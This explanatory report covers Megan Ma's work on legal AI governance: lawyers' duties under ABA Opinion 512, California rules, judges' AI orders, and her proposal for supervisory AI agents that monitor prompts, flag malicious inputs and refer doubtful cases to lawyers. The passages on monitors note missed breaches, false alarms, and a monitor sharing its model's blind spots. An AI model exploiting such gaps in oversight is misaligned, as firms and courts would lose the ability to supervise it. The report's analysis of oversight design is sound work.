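# Megan Ma on governing legal AI and lawyers' professional duties

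## Who is Megan Ma, and which duties already bind lawyers who use AI?

Megan Ma is a legal scholar at Stanford Law School who studies how lawyers work with generative AI, which in legal practice mostly means large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. American lawyers who use these tools owe enforceable duties to their clients and the courts, and nearly all of these duties are older than the technology. In her 2024 writing, Ma argues that the existing duties largely cover AI, but that lawyers lack a way to carry them out in daily work.

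Ma earned her doctorate in law at Sciences Po in Paris, where she also lectured on AI and legal reasoning. In January 2024 she was assistant director of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics (the use of computing to analyze and apply law). A podcast host at the law firm Seyfarth has introduced her as CodeX's associate director. According to her Stanford Law School profile, *Megan Ma*, she now directs the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab, or liftlab, and remains a research fellow at CodeX. She is also managing editor of the MIT Computational Law Report and co-chairs the AI task force of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organization whose court administers international arbitrations.

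Ma set out her position in *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2024), an article with John Nay, founder of the regulatory AI company Norm Ai. Drawing on the work of a task force at MIT, they wrote that lawyers' existing responsibilities "largely account for" how they should use generative AI. They thought the open question was how to put those duties into practice. They proposed supervisory AI agents, programs that monitor the use of another AI system and refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer.

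### Mata v. Avianca and the conduct rules

Ma and Nay began with the case that had alarmed the profession the year before. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan and asked the judge to dismiss it because Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The lawyers stood by the decisions even after the court questioned them. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000. He also dismissed the suit as untimely.

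To do this, Castel relied on a long-standing rule of federal procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. He needed no rule about AI, and to that extent the case supports Ma.

A sanction of this kind punishes conduct in one lawsuit. Professional conduct rules reach further, because a lawyer who breaks them can be disciplined and even lose the license to practice. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, drafts Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which are binding only once a state adopts them, usually with changes and through its highest court. Ethics opinions, in which a bar committee explains how it reads the existing rules, are weaker. Of the states that have taken a position on lawyers' use of AI, the majority have relied on this weaker form, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes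 Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), and these opinions are persuasive but do not always carry disciplinary force.

### What ABA Formal Opinion 512 asks

The ABA's ethics committee published its opinion on generative AI on July 29, 2024, six months after Ma and Nay's article. Browning and Brescia reprint the text in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. The committee added no duty to the Model Rules. It explained what the existing duties require of lawyers who use these tools, so the opinion is a fair test of whether those duties adequately cover generative AI.

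The first duty is competence, under Rule 1.1. Lawyers must have a reasonable and current understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become AI experts. Competence also requires checking the output, and how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize a large set of long contracts need not reread them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller subset against the documents and found them accurate. A tool built for legal work, or a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less review. Lawyers are responsible for the work however much they review it, and they may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. The committee also thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

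This standard requires verification to be "appropriate" but gives no procedure for deciding how large the test subset should be or when an update to the tool makes the old test worthless. Ma's complaint about implementation is persuasive here.

The committee was more specific about confidentiality (Rule 1.6). Some tools learn from what users type, so facts about one client may appear in an answer to someone else. This can happen within a single firm, including across an ethical wall, which keeps certain lawyers away from a matter. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's matter into a self-learning tool. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why she is using the tool, what information it would expose, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit.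 At a minimum, lawyers should read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy or consult someone who has. The committee limited its conclusion about consent to the tools available in 2024 and noted that changes in the technology might alter it.

Under the duty to communicate with clients in Rule 1.4, lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks about their use of AI. They must also tell the client without being asked when the tool's output will influence a significant decision, for example when a lawyer uses it to estimate how a lawsuit will end or to choose a jury, and when its use affects the fee. Lawyers do not have to disclose every use, and the committee left other situations to the facts of each case.

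The duty of candor to courts was harder to apply, because Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court, and a lawyer fooled by a chatbot may not know a statement is false. The committee turned to Rule 8.4(c), which covers dishonesty and misrepresentation, and concluded that even an unintentional misstatement can fall under it. Before filing anything, lawyers must check AI output for accuracy and correct any errors, including invented cases, misleading arguments, and omissions of controlling precedent.

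Rules 5.1 and 5.3 deal with supervision. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that junior lawyers and nonlawyer staff follow their professional obligations when they use it. Junior lawyers and staff also need training. For outside vendors, the committee carried over its older advice on outsourcing and cloud storage, which is that lawyers should investigate the vendor's security, find out whether the tool keeps client data, and make sure the duty to protect that data is enforceable.

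The old rules applied to lawyers' use of AI in principle, though for the duty of candor the committee needed a second rule to cover honest mistakes.

### The MIT Task Force's principles

A group with ties to Ma's circle had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law released version 0.2 of its principles on June 2, 2023, three weeks before Castel imposed his sanction. According to The Legal Tech Lab's *MIT's Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law*, the research arm of law.MIT.edu convened the group and Dazza Greenwood chaired it. Ma and Nay say it began with a brainstorming session at a Stanford workshop on generative AI and law, while according to Peer to Peer (2023), a legal technology association's magazine, events like the Mata case prompted it.

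The seven principles are duties that a lawyer owes when using AI:

1. confidentiality to the client;
2. fiduciary care, the care owed by someone whom another person trusts to act for them;
3. client notice and consent;
4. competence in using and understanding AI applications;
5. fiduciary loyalty to the client;
6. regulatory compliance and respect for the rights of third parties;
7. accountability and supervision, with human oversight of all use and output.

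The Task Force marked the third principle with an asterisk and added that "consent may not always be required". It referred lawyers to existing best practices and asked for views on when consent might be advisable or necessary. Citing the principle as a flat rule that clients must agree to AI use omits this qualification.

The group also wrote two examples for each principle, one of conduct that violates it and one of conduct that follows it. In the confidentiality examples, a lawyer breaches the duty by putting client secrets into prompts when the provider's terms allow it to share them with third parties or train its models on them. A lawyer meets the duty by keeping such information out of prompts, for instance by adequately anonymizing them, or possibly by securing contractual and other safeguards, including the client's consent. Ma and Nay valued these examples because they tied familiar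 duties to everyday acts.

None of the seven principles names candor to courts, the duty at issue in Mata, although a lawyer could bring it under regulatory compliance. A commentator on legal technology made much the same point in *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law* (2023), suggesting that the Task Force rewrite the fifth principle because a lawyer in litigation owes a duty to the court as well as to the client. The commentator also wanted the group to include more practicing lawyers and coordinate with the ABA. The Task Force had called the draft incomplete and invited comment.

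It is uncertain whether Ma belonged to the Task Force. She had close links to its host. She edits a journal there, and in January 2024 she was a co-instructor at the workshop *2024 MIT IAP ComputationalLaw* (2024), which Greenwood led. But she and Nay wrote about the Task Force in the third person and described collaborating with law.MIT.edu on its next phase as future work. The principles are the group's, and only an endorsement of them can safely be attributed to Ma.

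### California, from guidance toward rules

The idea that existing duties suffice next appeared in California, where the State Bar, the agency that regulates the state's lawyers, published Practical Guidance on generative AI on November 16, 2023. The guidance listed the 16 most relevant rules. Ma and Nay called it "an extension of the MIT Task Force principles and guidelines", but State Bar officials Wilson and Doherty gave a different account in *Generative AI in legal practice* (2024). They described a working group that included experts, reviewed the conduct rules, statutes, case law and ethics opinions, attended product demonstrations and surveyed all licensed lawyers. They did not mention MIT. Ma and Nay's claim could still be true, since some of the unnamed experts may have brought the Task Force's draft with them. A resemblance between the two texts would not prove it, because both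 groups started from much the same professional duties.

The 2023 guidance was not binding. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court, through its executive officer, directed the State Bar to consider moving the guidance's principles into the official comments on the conduct rules (Navarrete, 2025, *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct*). It also asked the Bar to consider agentic AI, meaning programs that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention.

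The State Bar of California's trustees approved new guidance on May 14, 2026, according to the bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. The *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaces the 2023 version. It requires lawyers to strengthen their oversight of a system as they give it more autonomy, and it prohibits them from letting AI file documents or communicate with a court on its own. In a footnote, the drafting committee placed the supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence, which applies to every lawyer, including those who practice alone and manage nobody.

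The other track would change the comments to six conduct rules, which cover competence, client communication, confidentiality, candor, and the supervision of lawyers and of nonlawyers. The committee softened its proposals after a first round of public comment. LawNext reported that the spring draft on competence would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used for a client. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under the June version lawyers would exercise professional judgment about all aspects of their AI use, and the explicit duty to verify would remain for cited legal authorities. The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. The proposals appear to be still pending, and the California Supreme Court makes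 the final decision.

Observers disagree about how much the proposed amendments would add. LawNext's reporter expected them to make AI-specific obligations enforceable, and thought lawyers' continuing mistakes had proved wrong anyone who called the changes unnecessary. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) points out that the proposals revise only the comments, not the rules themselves. The State Bar calls the amendments "clarifying" and holds, as Ma does, that the current rules already govern AI. Disciplinary proceedings over AI use have already begun without the new wording. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* concerns a lawyer accused of using nonexistent citations drafted with AI, whom a State Bar judge declined to refer to an alternative discipline program.

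The legislature went further than the bar. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574, which limits the use of AI in law practice from January 1, 2027. It was part of the package covered in Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. Carolino (2026) reported in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the statute forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires reasonable steps to verify its output. It also bars them from filing any paper with citations that nobody has personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads that last requirement as covering every citation, including one supplied by an associate or copied from an earlier brief. On that reading, the statute also tightens the rules for work done without AI, which is hard to describe as applying an old duty to a new tool.

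Bar groups disagree about whether guidance is enough. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework for AI in the Model Rules themselves, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The New York State Bar Association chose guidelines instead, and its House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. Florida's bar has kept to advisory opinions. Its latest proposal would keep AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, as Robert (2026) reported on December 3 in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. The ABA committee set nearly the same limit in 2024, citing an earlier Florida opinion as its source.

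## How would she have lawyers meet their duties of competence and supervision?

Ma and Nay saw a gap between lawyers' duties and their daily work. It is clearest in supervision, because a partner cannot read every prompt her associates type. A supervisory AI agent would read the prompts for her.

### The alarm in the self-driving car

Ma and Nay took the idea from self-driving cars. By their account, debate about those cars began with vague questions of safety and liability and soon turned to the devices that alert a driver to take back the wheel. They argued that successful oversight often combines people and machines and has three parts: continuous automated monitoring, an alert, and defined guidelines for verification. In a law firm, the monitor would follow the exchange between a lawyer and a language model, the alert would flag a doubtful exchange for a person, and the guidelines would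 set out what that person should check.

Ma had worked on self-driving cars for the Canadian government. In an interview with Legal Talk Network (2024), she recalled research into sounds that alert a driver without scaring them, because a frightened driver may freeze and cause the accident. She hoped for equally careful signals in generative AI. She returned to the analogy in Josef's *When should lawyers step in?*, where she argued that nobody will eliminate all the risk, so designers should work on signaling when a human should take over.

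The analogy is weaker in that a driver who hears the alarm can look up and see the truck, while a lawyer warned about an invented case sees a name and citation that look like any others and has to look them up. But lawyers usually have more time than drivers, since a brief can wait an hour, which makes the analogy stronger in that respect. An alarm for lawyers should therefore do more to explain the problem than to startle them. Ma and Nay wanted their agents to point out what might be wrong and under which rule.

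The guidelines for verification are the hardest part to supply. Ma and Julian Nyarko, liftlab's faculty director, once asked 12 experienced attorneys to find the problems in a dozen contracts. All 12 thought the contracts were bad, but their reasons did not overlap, according to Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted*. Software can look for a Social Security number, which everyone recognizes, but it is much harder to write a guideline for whether a contract is good enough when experienced lawyers disagree about what is wrong with it.

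### What the demonstration did

Ma and Nay tried out their design on a chatbot that answered questions about one area of regulation. One supervisory AI agent used a language model to judge whether a user's question fell within that area. If not, the system sent the question and the chatbot's answer to a human lawyer for review. A second agent looked for malicious inputs and ended the session if it suspected one. A third ended the session when it was at least moderately confident that the user had entered personal data. The screen labeled each message as written by a human or an AI.

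The paper links the attack check to lawyers' duty to comply with the law, and the labels to their duties of disclosure and communication about the use of AI.

Only the first check brings in a lawyer, while the other two close the conversation. More seriously, no check tests whether the chatbot's answer is true. If the chatbot answered a question within its scope by inventing a case, as happened in *Mata*, the answer would pass. The check for personal data is also narrower than the duty of confidentiality. A company's secret plan to buy a rival may contain no personal data, but the company's lawyer must still protect it. A firm could add checks for these things, and Ma and Nay wrote that agents could compare content with whatever regulations or guidance applied, but they demonstrated only some of the easier cases.

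Norm Ai (2025), Nay's company, published a more modest version of the article on September 15, 2025. This version describes the demonstration as a simple illustration and "not a full-fledged solution". Its summary of the checks describes the software as "predicting" whether an input is an attack or contains personal data, which is more accurate than "determining", the word used in the original.

In 2024 Ma and Nay wrote that generalist agents, able to act across different domains as fluidly as a person, were not possible with the models of the day. Norm Ai kept that sentence, though it is now out of date. The company's *An effort toward bringing AI agents into the legal fold* describes agents that are beginning to negotiate contracts and decide compliance questions. Nay adds there that agents can now produce plausible work on economically important tasks, but that deploying them requires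 legal accountability.

A lawyer can read a chatbot's answer before using it, but an agent may have opened files, sent emails and revised a contract before anyone looks. The monitor would therefore have to check actions before the agent takes them and detect when a series of harmless steps adds up to a breach. Better models should also make better monitors, though a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems.

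### False alarms and missed breaches

Ma and Nay did not count how many breaches their agents caught or missed, or how often the agents stopped a harmless conversation.

In an invented example, a firm's lawyers enter 1,000 prompts, 10 of which breach a duty. The monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless prompts. On average, it catches 9.5 breaches and raises 49.5 false alarms, so only about 16% of its 59 alerts are real. Most alerts are false because harmless prompts outnumber breaches by 99 to 1. A reviewer who finds about five false alarms for every breach may soon start dismissing alerts unread. If the monitor flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, the firm would get about 19 alerts, and roughly half would be real. A firm choosing such a product should ask what share of harmless prompts it flags, as well as what share of breaches it catches.

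The lack of figures matters more because Nay had a commercial interest. His company, Norm Ai, sells regulatory AI agents, and the article used its platform as an example of what agents for specific tasks could already do. Stanford Law School's *Norm Ai joins Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX)* (2025) says the company became a corporate affiliate of CodeX in August 2025, less than three weeks before the company published its version of the article. *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance* reports that Norm Ai and CodeX planned to study compliance agents that supervise business agents under human oversight. Norm Ai has since taken a $50 million investment from Blackstone and launched its own law firm.

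This is a reason to want tests by people with no stake in the product, though it doesn't show that the design is bad. Nyarko and his Stanford colleague Daniel Ho have complained that law firms are investing in legal AI without independent review, and their complaint applies equally to software that supervises AI.

The monitor in the example also misses one breach in 20, and Ma and Nay do not say who is responsible when it does. Under the ABA opinion, it would normally be the lawyer. A firm might recover money from the vendor if its contract allows, but it cannot pass on professional discipline. For a supervising lawyer, discipline depends on whether she made reasonable efforts. She could cite the monitor as one such effort, but she would struggle to explain why relying on it was reasonable if she had never asked how often it failed.

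The best reply for Ma and Nay is to compare the monitor with the supervision lawyers actually get. A partner who spot-checks 20 of the 1,000 prompts at random has about an 80% chance of seeing none of the 10 breaches. The monitor finds nine or ten, and the partner still decides what to do about them. The comparison is persuasive for breaches that software can recognize, provided the partner does not assume that unflagged prompts are free of breaches. Ma's later remarks fit this division of labor. In Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers use AI to push the boundaries of what's possible* (2025), she counted accountability, advocacy, transparent reasoning and client-centered judgment among the things that define quality in legal work.

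### Competence and misplaced trust

An alert helps only if the person who receives it can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ma has discussed this problem mainly in interviews. In Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, she described "the fallacy of the Oracle," in which people ask a chatbot a question and treat the response as some form of truth. She thought the technology was alluring because it was so approachable, and she added that the models are sycophantic. She mentioned a study in which people found ChatGPT's replies to medical questions more empathetic than those of human doctors. A reassuring tone can likewise persuade a lawyer to trust an answer that gets the law wrong.

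Near the end of the interview, she came close to recommending the effect she had warned about. When the host asked how the public would come to trust a voice AI system that took their calls to legal aid, she replied that a familiar, empathetic voice might at least create the illusion of familiarity, and that trust could grow from there. Trust built that way would not depend on how well the system worked.

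In Eudia's *Dr. Megan Ma On The Future of AI in Legal*, she called hallucinations "a red herring". She argued that language models were never meant to be 100% accurate, so people who understand them will choose suitable tasks, and hallucination becomes a secondary concern. For work that demands complete accuracy, she suggested older expert systems, which follow fixed rules and give the same response every time. This is good advice about choosing tools, but it goes too far. An expert system with a wrong rule will repeat the same error whenever that rule applies. Lawyers also use language models for research and briefs, where one invented case can lead to a sanction.

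When Legal Talk Network's hosts asked Ma what a technologically competent lawyer needs to know, she mostly explained why lawyers are bad at writing prompts. She expects they will never be power users. Partners give instructions in shorthand, and associates learn over the years to interpret the person as much as the task. She cited a partner who compared this to telling his children to mow the lawn, when he also means that they should get the mower out, put it back and rake up the leaves. She suggested an interface that lets lawyers write as they normally do and turns their instructions into detailed prompts in the background.

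She thus puts much of the burden of competence on the tools' designers. That is realistic, since few lawyers will study prompting. But lawyers must understand what their tools can and cannot do, and hidden prompts make that harder. A well-designed interface would show them how the software had interpreted their instructions.

### Can the models reason like lawyers?

Ma told Seyfarth that the models learn from "the product, not the process". They have learned from thousands of contracts and can imitate them, but they have not learned how the lawyers who wrote them spotted the issues. She concluded that the technology "lacks the ability to think like a lawyer" and that lawyers therefore cannot use it passively.

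A 2026 study from her lab is the most direct challenge to this view. Ma did not co-write it (the Sibo Ma listed as an author is someone else). According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 law professors created 40 questions of the kind that contracts students ask after class or in office hours. They wrote their own answers, then compared answers from AI and other professors without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of comparisons.

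*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compares law professors' answers with those of two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of NotebookLM with access to the casebook. In each of 2,918 comparisons, a professor chose the answer they would rather give a student, and could flag either one as harmful to learning. Professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues'. The AI advantage was nearly as large on hypotheticals, which ask students to apply the law to new facts, as on recall questions. Gemini won 74% of the comparisons on hypotheticals and 77% of those about cases and statutes. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the preference for AI.

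The professors judged finished answers, so their preferences cannot show how a model arrived at one, and Ma could still be right on that narrow point. The practical conclusion she drew from it has less support. If imitating the product left out the reasoning that lawyers value, the gap should have appeared in the hypotheticals, and it did not. The models have also changed. When Salinas and colleagues used another AI model as a judge to rank more systems, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it answers did significantly better than the same model without that step. Newer models also ranked above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

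The test covered short answers in one first-year subject. It didn't require finding out the facts, advising a worried client or deciding what to leave out of a brief. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study that tested chatbots on another kind of legal judgment, deciding what a reasonable person would think or do in a given situation. The chatbots performed well in some areas but also showed worrisome trends.

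Ma's own view seems to have shifted somewhat. In the Eudia interview, she said that current models pick up lawyers' implicit knowledge very quickly. She also described an experiment in which associates, general-purpose models and commercial legal tools did the same litigation tasks, and partners ranked the results blind. She said that machines had long outperformed lawyers at certain subtasks, though lawyers tend to believe they know best.

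### How will junior lawyers learn judgment?

Ma also worries about how junior lawyers will learn, a problem that becomes more pressing as the models improve. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing large amounts of routine work, which AI is taking over. She told Legal Talk Network of firms where first-year associates depended so heavily on AI tools that they had never drafted a contract by hand or learned what to look for in a template. An Anthropic lawyer told Stanford students in January 2026 that AI now performs most of the tasks that firms give to junior associates, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026). Anthropic sells such AI, but his claim is consistent with what Ma had heard from firms.

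This is also a problem for her own proposal, because a supervisory AI agent refers hard cases to an experienced lawyer, and the experienced lawyers of 20 years from now are today's associates.

Others share the concern. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, ask what learning to "think" like a lawyer will mean as language models spread through law schools and firms. Berkeley's law school has restricted students' use of AI for assignments and exams (ABA Journal, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*). Ma would rather use AI to replace the lost practice. In 2025 she told Stanford Report that technology should be apprenticed to the profession, not the other way round.

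Her team's best-known tool is a simulator for negotiating mergers and acquisitions, which it built with partners who had decades of experience. Junior associates practice the groundwork, such as negotiating the promises a seller makes about the company. They also learn to ask a client how an LLC files its taxes, because the answer affects how to structure the deal. At the senior level, users discover that the target, a software company, has had a cybersecurity incident, and they have to renegotiate. At the partner level, the client may want to abandon the deal. Users can see how the simulated opposing counsel views their position. They can also call in a specialist, which teaches them when to ask for help.

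The model that runs the simulator affects what associates learn from it. Ma told Eudia that when the simulator ran on a model from the French company Mistral, the other side almost always walked away. An associate who practiced only on that version might learn to be too cautious with real opponents.

The other strand of the work is AI versions of senior lawyers, which Ma calls legal personas. She interviews partners in intensive sessions she calls "downloading their brains", according to Stanford Report (2026), to capture their experience so that associates can consult it at any time. In one tool, a junior lawyer uploads a document and chooses a persona, which marks changes and explains them. The Ohio firm Vorys worked with liftlab on personas of 19 of its partners, and FindLaw's Mehta reports that the developers did not train them on the partners' past work product. That choice follows from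 Ma's complaint about product and process.

A persona may pass on a partner's habits along with her judgment. Ma has noted that associates pick up partners' dislikes of particular words. She hopes juniors will consult several personas and compare their strategies, which would help. But a persona's comments on a draft can't replace review by the partner, who still has the duty to supervise.

There is little evidence yet on whether these tools teach judgment. Stanford Law School says feedback from law firms has been positive, and a cross-examination simulator that liftlab developed with the firm Three Crowns won recognition at the *Financial Times* legal innovation awards in 2025. Some of the interest comes from firms with a stake in the work. Seyfarth, which hosted one of Ma's longest interviews, was among the firms developing personas with CodeX, according to Law360's *Lawyer AI Personas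 Are Coming To Law Firms*.

The professors' study does not settle the matter either, because it measured the quality of answers, not what students learned from them. Nyarko acknowledged this and did not recommend that law schools adopt AI tutors wholesale. *StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It compared students with AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and found that the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. A similar trial for lawyers could compare associates who train on the simulator with associates who train under a partner by testing both groups on a negotiation they have not seen before.

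## What should clients and courts be told about a lawyer's use of AI?

A client may agree to her lawyer's use of AI at the start of a case and never learn what the firm's associates typed into a chatbot six months later. In *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* (July 2024), Ma and Campbell Hutcheson, a collaborator at CodeX, described software that would hold a firm to its client's conditions. The project developed the supervisory AI agents that Ma had proposed with Nay earlier that year.

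### The "AI Professional Code of Conduct Officer"

Ma and Hutcheson planned an "AI Professional Code of Conduct Officer," a small model trained on the professional conduct rules and run locally, which in practice would mean on the firm's own computers. It would read what lawyers enter into the firm's AI tools and flag anything that seemed to breach confidentiality, the client's consent or attorney-client privilege, which protects private communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. It would stop the flagged text from reaching the AI tool and refer it to a human lawyer.

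Their early prototype drew on the California State Bar's 2023 guidance. A client chose how the firm could use and transfer her data, and how it could use generative AI. The model then monitored lawyers' behavior for possible conflicts with those choices.

Suppose a dentist named Elena Ruiz wants to leave her office lease early. In her settings, she lets the firm draft documents with AI but forbids the firm to send anything that identifies her to an outside provider. An associate types, "Write to Elena Ruiz's landlord and propose ending her lease in March." A local model checks the prompt before it leaves the firm. Ruiz allows the firm to draft the letter with AI but not to send her name outside, so the model holds the prompt and flags it for a lawyer. The lawyer might replace the name with "the tenant," ask Ruiz for permission or decide that the flag was a mistake.

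Ma and Hutcheson wrote that the program would redirect the input to "the human lawyer," but did not specify which lawyer. If the associate reviews her own prompt, the software has given her a useful reminder, but if a partner reviews it, the software has also helped the partner supervise.

The design turns a consent form into a condition that the firm checks every time someone writes a prompt, which is an improvement on a form that is signed and filed away. It also covers more than the check for personal data in Ma and Nay's demonstration, because Ruiz could forbid the firm to share her plans as well as her name. But the software enforces the consent she has already given and does not alert her when the facts behind it change. If the AI provider changes its terms and starts training on customers' prompts, her old settings may no longer reflect what she would want.

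A menu of settings also can't replace the conversation that the ABA opinion requires for informed consent. Without that conversation, Ruiz might forbid everything and pay for extra hours of work, or simply accept the firm's defaults. Some choices are also hard to express as settings, since nobody can list on the first day every significant decision that AI output may influence. And a client who wants no AI to process her files would have to make an exception for the model that enforces the ban.

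As with the earlier demonstration, Ma and Hutcheson gave no error rates and described no check on the AI tool's answers, so the letter to Ruiz's landlord could still cite an invented statute.

Ma and Hutcheson said little about lawyers' privacy. Monitoring every prompt exposes an associate's half-formed theories and the basic questions she would rather not ask a partner. Ma and Hutcheson also wanted to explore a browser plug-in that would extend the monitoring to AI tools outside the firm's own platforms. On a work laptop, the plug-in might also read an associate's health questions to a chatbot. A firm would need to decide who can see flagged prompts, how long to keep them and whether to use them in performance reviews. If it gets this wrong, lawyers may switch to AI tools on their phones, which the firm cannot monitor.

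The two hoped to release the prototype as open source in the short term. They don't seem to have done so, and it is unclear whether they built the plug-in. Anyone who revived the prototype would have to update it to reflect California's 2026 guidance.

### What judges require

Judges have set their own requirements, often through standing orders, which are general instructions to everyone who files papers in a particular judge's cases. The orders on AI differ widely in what they require.

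The mildest court orders on AI remind lawyers of duties they already have. For example, Judge Iain Johnston of the Northern District of Illinois pointed to the federal rules on signing court papers and discovery documents and added no requirement of his own, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

Other courts want to know whether a lawyer used AI. A local rule in the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use on the first page of a brief, under a special heading, according to lawyer Michelle Yeary's survey of such orders. Judge Stephen Vaden asked for more detail, ordering lawyers to name the tool and identify where in the filing they had used it. His order also protected clients by making lawyers certify that they had not exposed confidential information to an unauthorized party.

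In a certification of accuracy, a lawyer vouches for AI-generated content. Judge Olvera in the Southern District of Texas requires a person to check AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Judge Cronan in New York wants a detailed description of the steps the filer took to verify the authorities and facts the AI tool generated. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen in California asks for no separate certificate and treats the signature on a filing as confirmation that the signer has checked any AI-generated content.

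A few judges ban AI. Judge Newman in the Southern District of Ohio prohibits its use in preparing any filing, with exceptions for legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. He can punish a violation by dismissing the lawsuit. The Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for research, except AI embedded in traditional legal research tools. These exceptions now cover more than they used to, because search engines and legal databases write answers as well as find documents. A lawyer could obey either order and still read an AI-written summary of the law.

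Most orders concern the text of a filing. Judge Marty McGee of Cabarrus County, North Carolina, instead requires disclosure when AI creates, alters or analyzes evidence, but not when a lawyer uses it for research or drafting. According to RAILS (2026), he emphasizes in his order that lawyers are already responsible for what they file and that existing professional rules address the concerns about drafting. Ma and Nay take a similar view of lawyers' duties.

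It is hard to say how quickly these orders have spread. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 in February 2024, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. More than a third dated from May through July 2023, when the *Mata* case was in the news. In July 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 161 entries that require disclosure or verification, 402 that suggest caution and 5 that prohibit AI.

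The tracker's 161 entries include state courts, local rules and individual court decisions, while Law360's earlier count of 23 covered only standing orders by federal judges, so the two figures don't show a sevenfold increase. The tracker's categories also overlap, and Ropes & Gray list a single Colorado order under four of them. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* gives a better indication of the pace among federal judges, having found only a handful of new orders or guidelines in roughly the first half of 2025.

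### Are the orders worth the trouble?

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of California told Law360 that lawyers kept asking to be spared sanctions because they had not known that AI could invent cases. A public order makes that excuse harder to believe, and Kang also hoped it would show the public that courts were paying attention. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania, who wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game," compared her AI order to her requirement that people without a lawyer disclose any help from an attorney not appearing in the case.

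Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of Texas raised a concern beyond the risk of mistakes. In a passage that Yeary quotes, he pointed out that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients, while AI programs hold no allegiance to anyone. This is a good reason to keep a lawyer responsible for the brief, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of the drafting, since lawyers already draft with tools that aren't bound by an oath, such as word processors.

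Maura Grossman, who teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, feared that lawyers would respond by avoiding AI altogether. One California judge required the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally, although in large cases someone else usually checks the citations. That judge and Kang both told lawyers to keep their prompts. Grossman expected lawyers to object that this intrudes on their work product, the material they prepare for a lawsuit, which the law largely shields from the other side. Prompts can reveal which arguments a lawyer considered and which weaknesses worried her.

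Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge at Duke, worried that lawyers who appear before many judges are more likely to make mistakes if each judge has a tailor-made order. In the Northern District of Illinois, for example, Johnston issued a reminder, while Judge Coleman prohibits the use of AI to draft memoranda. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes, also in Illinois, issued an AI order and withdrew it almost a year later because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

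Grossman and Grimm preferred one rule for each district, adopted through the court's usual rulemaking process. The Northern District of Texas now has such a rule, but it lets the presiding judge require lawyers to identify the passages they prepared with AI. Judge Kacsmaryk, who sits in that district, also has his own certification requirement. Lawyers there still have to check what their judge requires.

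Daniel Linna of Northwestern University objected most strongly to bans, which take away a source of help from people who cannot afford a lawyer and do not qualify for legal aid. He was unsure whether the bans also covered AI tools built by legal aid groups. He suggested that judges themselves check citations filed by people without lawyers, using the research tools their courts already pay for. That would catch invented cases, though it would shift work onto judges and their clerks.

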